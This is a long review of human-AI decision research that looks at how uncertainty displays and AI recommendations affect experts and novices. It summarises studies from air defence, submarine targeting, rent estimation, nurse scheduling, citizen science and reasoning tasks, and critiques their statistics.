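In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), Maria Riveiro and colleagues asked 22 experienced air traffic operators to identify objects from uncertain sensor data in an air defence scenario and prioritize them. Operators in such situations have only a few minutes, and a late or wrong decision can have severe consequences.

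The researchers divided the operators into two groups and showed one group how uncertain the data were. Line thickness indicated the accuracy of the plotted sensor values. A translucent circle marked the area where a target might be, and a number between 0 and 1 gave the quality of its estimated track.

Operators who saw this information needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. They also chose "hostile" and "suspect" more often and assigned higher priorities. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many threats they caught or missed, how many false alarms they raised, or how confident they were. The extra information did not increase operators' reported workload or the time they took. By contrast, the doctoral thesis *Transparency for future semi-automated systems* found that explaining a system's workings to operators can improve their performance but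 may require more time and effort from them.

Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when they are uncertain and safety is at stake. Experts could also behave this way because they weigh how bad each mistake would be. Suppose an operator thinks that missing an attacker is 20 times as bad as treating a harmless aircraft as hostile. The operator should then choose "hostile" whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. An aircraft that looks 97% likely to be harmless has a 3% chance of attacking, which is below this threshold. If the display shows that the aircraft's track is unreliable, the operator might lower the 97% to 90%, and "hostile" becomes the better choice even though the operator hasn't assumed the worst. Choosing "hostile" also isn't always cautious, since it could lead to an attack on a harmless aircraft.

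Choosing "hostile" more often should normally catch more real threats and raise more false alarms. The study may have been too small to detect this. With 11 people in each group, a difference has to be about 1.25 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, so the researchers could have missed moderate effects of the display on accuracy, confidence, workload or time.

The study cannot show whether experience made the operators cautious, because all of them were experienced. Novices might have chosen "hostile" just as often. The study also doesn't measure reliance on AI advice, because it varied a display of sensor uncertainty, not a recommendation that operators could accept or reject. Riveiro, Helldin and Falkman (2014) discuss it in *Influence of meta-information on decision-making*, alongside a separate study that comes closer to measuring such reliance, in which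 air traffic operators saw qualifiers attached to a support system's own proposals.

### Novices and experts with the same display

Riveiro (2016), in *Visually supported reasoning under uncertain conditions*, compared how novice and expert air traffic operators identified threats from uncertain data. The experts were significantly more confident in their decisions but not significantly more accurate. They took somewhat longer on average, though not significantly, and opened the detailed information about each object more often. Riveiro suggests that the experts may have understood the situation better.

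None of the novices said that the uncertainty display made them more confident. The display may still have helped them, because learning that data are unreliable should sometimes make people less confident. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people who are more confident in their own answer are less likely to use advice. Experts who are more confident but no more accurate might therefore overrule good recommendations, although Riveiro didn't test this.

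Experience made more difference in an experiment with submarine officers. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013) asked 15 officers to decide when they knew another vessel's position well enough to hit it with a torpedo. Passive sonar only listens, so it gives the direction of a sound but not the distance, course or speed of its source. The officers saw a best estimate of all three, along with alternative estimates. Each officer worked through one scenario with the alternatives drawn on maps and plots, and another with them listed in a table.

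The officers, who all taught at the US Submarine School, had spent an average of nine years in the Navy. The seven who taught the skills needed for the task counted as experts, and the eight who taught other subjects, such as navigation, counted as non-experts. The experts hit the target 84% of the time, whichever display they used. The non-experts hit it 75% of the time with the maps and plots but 54% of the time overall, which implies that they hit it about a third of the time with the table.

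Kirschenbaum and colleagues had expected the spatial display to help everyone. They concluded that experts are practised enough to work with any display, while non-experts struggle to turn a table of numbers into a mental picture. The officers' remarks as they worked offer some support for this. About 31% of remarks with the table, and 27% with the spatial display, contained conclusions that the officers could not have read directly off the screen.

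The statistics raise doubts about these results. The paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, a total of 37 outcomes, but 15 officers with two scenarios each should have produced only 30. It gives the difference between experts and non-experts as p < 0.02, although the test statistic corresponds to about 0.05. It also calls the difference between the displays significant, with a hit rate across both groups of 80% for the spatial display and 62% for the table, but with so few attempts an ordinary test would give a p-value above 0.2.

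The spatial display also contained more information, because it graded every possible solution while the table listed only the most likely ones. Every officer saw uncertainty information in some form, since submariners are used to having it. The experiment suggests that the format matters more to less experienced people, but it did not test whether they do better with uncertainty information than without it.

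### Predicting rents with a model's help

In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of showing people uncertainty information with a model's predictions. Participants estimated the monthly rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. One group saw only the predictions. Four other groups also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were. The curve was a narrow bell for one group, a wide bell for another, a lopsided hump for the third and a pair of humps for the fourth. The researchers drew the curves by hand, so the curves did not reflect the model's real uncertainty.

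The version published in 2023 covers 190 people, of whom 69 had lived in off-campus housing in or around Cambridge. These 69 started with estimates closer to the model's predictions and changed them less after seeing the predictions. The two groups' final estimates were about equally far from the predictions. The gap closed whether or not people saw an uncertainty curve, so the prediction alone seems to have been enough.

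People who saw a bell curve with the model's prediction ended up $49 closer to that prediction, on average, than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.004). Even a wide curve, which indicated that the model was unsure, had this effect. People may have taken the curve as a sign that the model was sophisticated, or paid more attention to the prediction because it came with a picture.

How much a person should care about the width depends on how much they know already. The formula for the best weight on advice, applied to the narrow and wide bells (standard deviations of $80 and $250), gives these values:

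| Typical error of the person's own estimate | Best weight, narrow bell | Best weight, wide bell |
|---|---|---|
| $400, someone new to the area | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| $150, someone who knows local rents | 0.78 | 0.26 |

The typical errors are invented, and the calculation assumes that the person's errors and the model's are unrelated. A newcomer should rely heavily on the model whether it is confident or unsure, so ignoring the width does little harm. Someone who knows local rents should mostly follow the model when it is confident and mostly overrule it when it is unsure. The former residents therefore had more reason to use the width, but McGrath and colleagues found similar patterns in both groups.

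Familiarity with machine learning seemed to matter more than knowledge of Cambridge. The 52 participants with a strong machine learning background moved their answers furthest when the curve was a narrow bell, and their response varied significantly with the type of curve (p = 0.025). Other participants showed no clear pattern. Only 8 to 15 of the people with a strong background saw each version, so this result is tentative and needs further research.

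The experiment measured agreement with the model rather than accuracy, because the seven apartments were hypothetical and had no true rents. The researchers used the model's predictions in their place when awarding bonuses. Having lived in Cambridge is also a weak form of expertise, and McGrath and colleagues expect that local estate agents would differ more from novices. Displays of uncertainty also do not always increase agreement. McGrath and colleagues describe a later experiment by Leffrang and Müller, in which people were less willing to follow forecasts of how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy when the display made the uncertainty more prominent.

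### Experienced planners who misread the display

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) found that hospital staff who knew their field well could still misunderstand a common way of showing uncertainty. They tested a prototype that forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent. Twelve of the 16 participants were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts as part of their job and rated their scheduling experience at 4.8 out of 5 on average. The other four were nurses, who rated theirs at 2.5.

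Participants used the forecasts without uncertainty information, with a shaded band around the forecast line, and with the band plus a record of past forecasts. A wider band meant a less certain forecast. The table shows how well participants picked the right days, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly named ones.

| | Forecast only | With band | With band and past forecasts |
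|---|---|---|---|
| Days that needed a change to the shift plan | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Days with the highest staff absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Days with the least certain absence forecast | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Days with the most certain care forecast | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Confidence in their decisions, out of 7 | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

Participants could read the forecasts, but many misread the uncertainty band, looking for the days when it was highest or lowest instead of widest or narrowest. An on-screen note explained what the width meant, but the mistakes persisted. Adding the band significantly lowered people's confidence in their decisions without helping them learn which forecasts to doubt.

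Some participants also questioned what they could do with the information. One said "it's not much use to me if the program says that it's uncertain", but described scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Another thought the display would be most useful to people new to the job. Rollwagen and colleagues did not compare how well managers and nurses read the bands, and four nurses would have been too few for a reliable comparison.

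People with more experience with digital scheduling tools reported somewhat more trust in the prototype (r = 0.28), while scheduling experience made no significant difference. In the rent experiment, too, familiarity with the technology seemed to matter more than familiarity with the subject. The correlation with trust in the prototype is uncertain, however, because the analysis appears to treat each person's five questionnaires as if they came from five different people.

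### Do novices ignore the information, misread it or gain from it?

Novices seem more likely to misread information about uncertainty than to ignore it. In the rent experiment, the curves brought people closer to the predictions overall, which probably would not have happened if the participants without a machine learning background had ignored the curves. These participants appear to have missed the difference between a confident model and an unsure one. The experienced shift planners made a similar mistake, so misreading is not limited to novices.

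Research has found that people often reason better with information about uncertainty than without it, so misreading is not a good reason to hide it from laypeople. The laypeople tested by Marusich and colleagues became slightly more accurate when they saw how uncertain the AI was. Many scientists nonetheless believe that the public cannot understand uncertainty and should see only a single prediction, according to *Where Are You?*, a study of location displays like those in satellite navigation.

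*Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* reports a similar gain among people identifying plants and animals in pictures. The AI's recommendations made participants more accurate and more confident. Adding the AI's probability for each label, shown as numbers and visually, raised accuracy further without significantly raising confidence. This is useful because advice can otherwise make people overconfident.

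Whether people benefit from uncertainty information probably depends much on its format. Rollwagen and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening, in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when the AI's uncertainty appeared as a frequency. A frequency such as "wrong in 20 of 100 cases like this" takes less interpretation than the width of a band. More detail does not always help. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, describes a target identification task in which people did worse with both a symbol for uncertainty and a written confidence label than with the symbol alone.

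## Do people without expertise follow AI advice more or less than experts do?

Most of the evidence suggests that AI advice changes the answers of less skilled people more than those of experts, possibly because novices have little else to base their answers on. But people who believe they are skilled tend to resist advice, and some of them are novices who overrate their own ability. Novices might also follow advice less because they cannot judge whether it is good.

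### Comparisons with professionals

*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research by Arnold and colleagues on tasks such as financial analysis and auditing. In that research, novices were much more likely than experts to follow a system's recommendations, while experts first wanted a strong argument based on knowledge of the field.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings. Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) found that professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made the professionals less accurate. In research by Jussupow and colleagues, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and novices were more easily misled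 by wrong advice.

An experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021), described in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), provides less direct evidence. Doctors saw chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, but the researchers told some of them that the advice came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. These ratings measure an attitude rather than reliance, and the less expert group were still doctors.

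### Different levels of skill at the same task

Inkpen and colleagues compared people with different levels of skill at Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or has stalled.

The researchers recruited 58 existing players. Each judged 40 videos alone and later another 40 with recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of the vessels in each set had stalled, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers then divided the players into three groups by their accuracy without the AI.

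| | Low performers (16) | Mid-performers (33) | High performers (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 67% | 74% | 88% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 67% | 73% |
| Agreement expected if the AI had no influence | 51% | 59% | 69% |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 64% | 40% | 20% |

Low performers appear to have relied on the AI more than high performers did, although the two groups agreed with it about equally often. The fourth row estimates how often each group would have agreed with the AI without seeing its advice, assuming that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Agreement exceeded this estimate by about 23 points for low performers, 8 points for mid-performers and 4 points for high performers.

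Low performers had more mistakes to correct, but they also corrected a larger share of them. On the same assumption, correct advice removed about 54% of the mistakes that low performers would otherwise have made, compared with 29% for mid-performers and 22% for high performers. The 22% figure is especially uncertain because it comes from only nine people.

Sorting people by a single score can exaggerate the differences between them, because some low performers may just have had a bad round. But in a separate practice round without the AI, the three groups scored 53%, 68% and 83%, so most of the difference in skill was real.

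Low performers rejected 23% of the AI's correct recommendations. They scored 67%, but would have scored 75% if they had copied every answer. People who can barely do a task alone may therefore rely on AI more than others do and still reject too much good advice.

### The players who said they ignored the AI

Six players said they ignored the AI's recommendations. All six were mid-performers, and four were less accurate in the round with the AI than in the one without it. Inkpen and colleagues conclude that mid-performers struggled to decide whether to use the AI, and that those who ignored it often did worse.

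All six people who ignored the AI were mid-performers. This makes sense because their accuracy was closest to the AI's, so they had less to gain from its advice than low performers did. If ignoring the AI had nothing to do with skill, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six would be mid-performers. But the researchers did not set out to test this, and six people are too few to establish a pattern.

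The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence. One of the six went from 60% to 55% and another from 75% to 70%, a difference of two videos out of 40 in each case. Someone who ignored the AI would do worse in the second round about half the time by chance. These players probably just missed the improvement they could have made with the AI's help, since mid-performers as a whole gained about 6 points.

### An AI whose mistakes people can catch

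Mid-performers' results also depended on the kinds of mistakes the AI made. Inkpen and colleagues gave each player one of three versions, all 75% accurate overall:

- a balanced version, which was right on 75% of stalled vessels and 75% of flowing ones;
- a version that was right on 95% of stalled vessels but only 55% of flowing ones;
- a version that was right on 55% of stalled vessels and 95% of flowing ones.

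Players working alone were right on 57% of stalled vessels and 75% of flowing ones. The AI version that was good at finding stalls therefore made up for their main weakness. Nearly all its mistakes were false alarms about flowing vessels, which players could often recognise. They agreed with 32% of this version's wrong recommendations, compared with 44% for the balanced version and 52% for the version that missed stalls.

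Mid-performers improved from 70% to 80% with the version that was good at finding stalls, but by only about 4 points with the other two. Six of the eight mid-performers who used the stall-finding version became more accurate than the AI, compared with 7 of the 25 who used the others. The groups are small, and the version made no significant difference to accuracy across all 58 players.

Players could benefit without understanding the AI's weaknesses. Most thought it made as many mistakes on stalled vessels as on flowing ones, whichever version they had. They seem to have judged each recommendation by looking at the video, which requires some skill. That may be why the choice of version made no significant difference to low performers.

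### People who consider themselves experts

Wolczynski and colleagues measured how much expertise people believed they had, rather than how skilled they were. In their preregistered experiment, 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

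One group received AI advice on every decision. For the other, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions and displayed "No advice available," which the researchers call AI abstention. They had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help.

On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The table shows how often people switched to it. The 115 people who rated their financial skills highest count as perceived experts.

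| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI always gave advice, people who did not consider themselves experts switched choices almost twice as often as those who did. People who had already picked a good option gained nothing by switching. But even after the researchers controlled for whether the first choice was good, and for confidence and response times, the odds of switching for people who considered themselves experts were about a third of the odds for those who did not.

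When the AI sometimes withheld advice, perceived experts switched about 15 points more often. Everyone else switched about 5 points less often, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The increase among perceived experts seems to come from preventing a decline over the session. When the AI always gave advice, they used it to correct 56.7% of their bad first choices early in the session and 41.4% later. When it sometimes withheld advice, the share rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%. These figures come from few decisions, and the decline on its own was not statistically significant (p = 0.082).

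Wolczynski and colleagues argue that people who already have a firm view find it tiring to judge one recommendation after another. Perceived experts reported about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice, while other participants reported no change. But the researchers estimate that the lower burden raised switching by only 2.3 percentage points, so something else must explain most of the 15-point difference.

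The researchers also checked whether actual skill could explain the results. People's perceived expertise predicted how they responded to abstention, but how often their first choices were good did not. The researchers conclude that people's beliefs about their competence matter more here than their actual competence. But eight decisions are a rough measure of financial skill, so the study could have missed a real effect of skill.

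### Familiarity without skill

Perceived and actual expertise can even point in opposite directions. Schaffer and colleagues had 529 crowd workers repeatedly play the Diner's Dilemma, in which three diners split the bill equally and each orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. In a single round, a diner does better by ordering lobster, but all three do better if everyone orders hotdogs. The other two diners were computer programs that mostly copied the player's previous order, and players had to work out how readily the programs would cooperate.

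When players moved the mouse over an AI adviser called the Dining Guru, it recommended a dish. Some players had an error-free version, and others had one of two less accurate versions. Beforehand, players rated how familiar they were with this game and similar ones. After some training, they took an 11-question test on the rules and the best choices.

Players who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test (β = −0.304). They also followed the adviser less often, by about 7 percentage points for each standard deviation of reported familiarity. Test scores had no direct effect on how often players followed the adviser.

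Players made the best choice in 59% of rounds. Always following the adviser would have raised that to 78% when it made no errors and 60% in its least accurate version. Yet players followed its advice in only 33% of rounds on average. They chose between two dishes, so even people who ignored the advice would match it about half the time. The measure therefore probably counts rounds in which players never looked at the advice as not following it. If so, familiarity may have mainly affected whether people asked for help.

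Players who claimed more familiarity also said they trusted the adviser more, even though they used it less. They may have thought its advice was good but that they could do better. Schaffer and colleagues also suggest that some players were being polite. Some players may also tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire contains. They would report both more familiarity and more trust, and if they were also careless, they would do badly on the test. This would weaken the evidence that the players were overconfident.

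Among the quarter of players who reported knowing the least, explaining the advice with a chart of the expected points for each dish raised the rate of following the adviser from about 30% to about 40%. The chart had no significant effect on the other players.

### The problem with measuring overconfidence after advice

The experiment by He and colleagues on logical reasoning questions is often cited as evidence that overconfident people reject good advice. Participants answered six questions, saw the AI's answers, four of which were right, and could change their own. They then estimated how many they had got right.

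| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switch rate | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR (switched when only the AI was right) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

However, both the estimate and the score cover answers people gave after seeing the advice, so rejecting good advice can make someone an overestimator by lowering their score.

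Suppose two people each get three of the six questions right at first and expect to finish with four. One switches to a correct recommendation and finishes with four, so the estimate is accurate. The other rejects the same recommendation, stays at three and counts as an overestimator, despite starting with the same skill and confidence. The experiment therefore shows that overestimating is correlated with rejecting advice, but not that overconfidence caused the rejection.

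He and colleagues also tried to correct people's self-assessments. Half of the participants took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. Participants who had overestimated themselves then assessed themselves more accurately, but their switch rate rose only from 0.31 to 0.36, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that overconfidence was not the main reason they rejected advice.

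Among people who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% after the tutorial. He et al. suggest that these people became overconfident or lost faith in the AI. Luck probably explains part of the drop, because people who score unusually well on six questions are likely to underestimate their score and to do less well on the next six.

### Ability and knowing one's ability

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, avoided this problem by measuring ability and confidence on cases where people had no AI advice. They asked 732 people to state the probability that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21, a task that requires no special training. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. These participants knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but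 less accurate than the best.

Ability here is the share of photographs that a person puts on the correct side of 21. Calibration is how closely the person's average confidence matches that share:

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

Someone who is right 65% of the time and 65% confident on average gets a perfect score of 0, while someone equally accurate but 85% confident scores −0.20. Both need advice equally, but the second person doesn't realize how much they need it because they overestimate their accuracy.

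Most participants were overconfident, with confidence exceeding accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The AI's help raised average accuracy by 6.9 points. The table shows the gains the researchers' statistical model implies for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
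| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

People with low ability gained more than people with high ability, and at each level of ability, well-calibrated people gained more than poorly calibrated people. Even poorly calibrated people with low ability gained 7 points, more than well-calibrated people with high ability. So overconfidence reduced the benefit for less able people but didn't make them reject advice altogether.

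Calibration seems to matter because it affects when people rely on the AI. More confident people did relatively badly when the AI was right, which suggests that they rejected good advice. Less confident people did relatively badly when it was wrong, which suggests that they accepted bad advice. 68% of participants with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, so they would have done better by deferring to it completely.

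Less able people also tended to be worse calibrated. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the AI reduced the accuracy gap between stronger and weaker participants by 34% and would have reduced it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The second figure is a projection from their model, and nobody in the experiment received calibration training.

### Do professionals show the same pattern?

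In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists who had assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Martin, who also worked on the age-guessing experiment, measured accuracy by the radiologists' agreement with a panel of five expert radiologists.

The radiologists had little room to improve, since they were right on 90.1% of assessments without the AI. With it, they were right on 90.6%. Radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower still gained about 0.7 points more from the AI, and those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 points more, with the other measure held constant.

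The result for calibration is less certain than the result for accuracy. It was significant in the main analysis (p = 0.026), but not when Martin used a different measure of calibration (p = 0.24) or looked only at the largest of the three groups of radiologists (p = 0.17). The direction of the effect stayed the same.

The radiologists responded to the AI's predictions but gained little from them. Caplin and colleagues report that the original analysis of this experiment, by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, found no improvement from the predictions, even though the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists. The radiologists combined the predictions poorly with their own judgements.

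### Does expertise matter more when the task is complex?

Novices may rely on AI most for complex tasks and not use it for simple ones. This would follow from the arithmetic even if novices and experts had the same attitude to AI. In the example below, the AI is 85% accurate on both the simple and the complex version of a task.

| | Accuracy alone | Change from always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
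| Novice, simple version | 85% | 0 points |
| Expert, simple version | 90% | −5 points |
| Novice, complex version | 55% | +30 points |
| Expert, complex version | 80% | +5 points |

Neither person has much reason to always follow the AI on the simple version, but the novice has far more reason than the expert to do so on the complex one. The AI's accuracy may also differ between the two versions. If it were only 60% accurate on the complex one, always following it would still raise the novice's accuracy by 5 points but would lower the expert's by 20.

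None of the experiments described here tested this directly by giving novices and experts both a simple and a complex version of the same task. The Stall Catchers experiment compared people of different skill levels but gave everyone the same kind of video. The crowd-counting experiments varied difficulty but used only crowd workers, and Riveiro and colleagues studied only experienced air traffic operators.

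Comparing results across studies is a poor substitute. Laypeople switched often on the financial decisions, while 30% of workers on the much simpler book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI. This fits the idea, but the two experiments also differed in the AI's accuracy, the feedback, the pay and how they measured reliance.

The indirect evidence is mixed. The low performers on Stall Catchers, who found the task hardest, changed their answers most. Estévez Almenzar also found that inaccurate systems disproportionately influenced non-experts when cases were hard. But on the logic questions, He and colleagues found that the least accurate quarter of participants switched in 27% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 46% for the most accurate quarter. Rejecting good advice lowered people's scores, so their low accuracy may partly be a result of switching less, which is the same problem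 as in the comparison based on overconfidence. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people always turn to AI when a task is too hard for them.

A direct test would need to record everyone's answers before they see the AI's advice, and compare novices' and experts' accuracy with the AI's on each version of the task. Finding enough experts would be difficult. Inkpen and colleagues managed to recruit only nine high performers. If each person does only one version, detecting a difference between the effects of complexity on novices and experts takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large difference between two groups.

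## Do people who say they ignored the AI really ignore it?

Some do, but what people say about it is weak evidence. In one experiment, more than half of the people who saw wrong suggestions denied being influenced by them, although the group as a whole was far less accurate than people who saw none. Records of behaviour are more informative, and they show that some people do answer as if the AI weren't there.

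### Why agreement cannot settle the question

If a person is 85% accurate on a two-option task, an AI is 84% accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 74% of cases (0.85 × 0.84 + 0.15 × 0.16) even when the person never looks at the AI's recommendations.

Over 50 reviews, that is about 37 matches for someone who ignored the AI, and chance could easily produce anything from 31 to 43. Someone who switched to the AI's answer in a third of disagreements would match it on about 41, so a researcher who has only the final answers cannot tell these two people apart.

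The word "ignored" is also ambiguous, since it can mean never reading the recommendation or reading it and rejecting it. Guo and colleagues define reliance only for people who form their own view and also consult the AI, so their measure excludes anyone who never reads the recommendation.

### What people say and what they do

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 laypeople to label short phrases that shoppers had written about a laptop or jacket they wanted. Twenty phrases were clear, such as one that mentioned memory and file storage, and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

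The software suggested labels that the researchers had scripted. Everyone saw correct suggestions for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, one group saw correct suggestions, another saw none, and a third saw wrong ones.

| Suggestions on ambiguous phrases | Accuracy on those phrases | Denied any influence | Rating of the software, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76% | 47% | 6.00 |
| None | 69% | – | 5.89 |
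| Wrong | 42% | 56% | 5.75 |

At least some of the 56% of people who denied being influenced by wrong suggestions must have been mistaken. If all of them were correct, they should have averaged about 69%, like the people who saw no suggestions. The other 44% would then have had to average only about 8% for the overall average to be 42%. With that split, the standard deviation of the scores would be at least 30 points, but it was 21.

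The denials are still understandable. People were describing the whole task, and on two-thirds of the phrases they would have chosen the suggested label anyway. Many who saw only correct suggestions may have been right to deny any influence, since their accuracy was 7 points higher than without suggestions, and that difference was not significant. The clear phrases never came with wrong suggestions, so the experiment shows influence only on the hard phrases.

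Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, also found that people misjudged how much an algorithm had influenced them. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. Participants worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and a biased one that overestimated by about 25 points. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had changed participants' estimates by equal amounts on the researchers' standardized measures. The changes were easy to miss because they were small. The biased algorithm shifted estimates by about 2 points.

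People sometimes notice that an AI has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to a participant's background and values, 59.2% of participants reconsidered, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Participants who received the fitted arguments also reported feeling more influenced than the others did, but they rated the AI as no more correct or trustworthy, so questions about trust alone would have missed the difference.

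### Wrong advice on questions people could often answer alone

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) compared people's answers with and without recommendations. Their 175 participants decided which of two similar animals a picture showed, such as a leopard or a jaguar, or which of two photographs contained more people. The recommendations came from real image-recognition models, which were right on 72% to 93% of test cases, but the researchers chose questions so that half the recommendations were wrong.

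| | Similar animals | Crowd sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a recommendation | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy with a correct recommendation | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy with a wrong recommendation | 21.9% | 35.4% |
| Agreement with a recommendation people could not see | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Agreement with a recommendation people could see | 84.4% | 77.5% |

Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points on both tasks. They made people miss about 62% of the answers they would otherwise have got right on animals and about 50% on crowds, so people resisted wrong advice somewhat better on crowds, the easier task.

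Suresh and colleagues conclude that people follow wrong recommendations even on tasks they mostly do correctly alone. That is accurate, but 58.7% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the animal questions are weak evidence about easy tasks. Following the AI was also sensible, because the models usually did better than people and participants had no feedback that could have shown them this selection of questions was unusual.

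The researchers also tested participants' knowledge of mathematics and logic, and of machine learning. They sorted people into five groups, which were about equally accurate without recommendations.

| Mathematics and logic | Machine learning | People | Did wrong recommendations significantly lower accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 59 | Yes |
| Low | Medium | 33 | Yes |
| High | Low | 33 | Yes |
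| High | Medium | 31 | Yes |
| High | High | 19 | Only when people had to watch videos about the AI |

When the recommendations were wrong, the group that scored high on both the mathematics and machine learning tests was significantly more accurate than every other group except the one with high mathematics and medium machine learning scores. Technical knowledge may therefore offer some protection, but the tests did not measure domain expertise. The group also had only 19 people, so a moderate drop in their accuracy could have gone undetected.

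### When people see the advice

People who see a recommendation alongside the problem can anchor on the AI's answer and look for reasons to agree with it. People asked to answer before seeing the recommendation can anchor on their own answer instead. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that delaying advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Experiments that collect first answers may therefore make people seem more dismissive of AI than they would be if they saw its answer from the start.

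Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a way to estimate reliance without asking people for their own answer before each AI recommendation. Sixty people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, with the AI's advice on some and no advice on others. A statistical model used the unaided answers to estimate what each person would have chosen alone, and then how often they switched when they had advice. The estimates were similar to the switching that the researchers observed directly in another 75 people, who did answer before seeing the advice. The method can estimate how often people switch across many answers, but it cannot show whether the AI changed any particular one.

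An AI can also gradually change people's first answers, so someone who never revises an answer after seeing the AI's may still have absorbed its bias. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, then saw the answer of an AI that chose "more sad" too often. Participants chose "more sad" for 49.9% of sets before they interacted with the AI, and for 61.4% by the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same faces.

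### Do long experiments produce over-reliance?

People may start by judging carefully and then accept more recommendations as they tire. If so, someone could truthfully remember ignoring the AI early on and still have followed it later. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether long series of trials cause over-reliance. Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some did all 50 in one session, and others did ten sessions of five.

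Agreement with the AI rose by about 11 percentage points over the 50 biographies, while people spent less and less time on each. Agreement with its wrong answers also rose in most conditions, by about 13 points from the first five biographies to the last five. Splitting the task into short sessions did not significantly change the average participant's over-reliance, and some participants found the repeated sessions annoying.

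The result is inconclusive because people may have become tired or come to trust the AI. There was also no group without AI, so some of the extra agreement with wrong answers could have come from careless readers making the same mistakes as the AI.

### Wrong answers from language models

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting one on others.

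When the AI's answer was wrong, people consulted it about half the time, and when they did, they gave its answer in 79.8% of cases. Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". But many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, since people working alone were right only 45.8% of the time.

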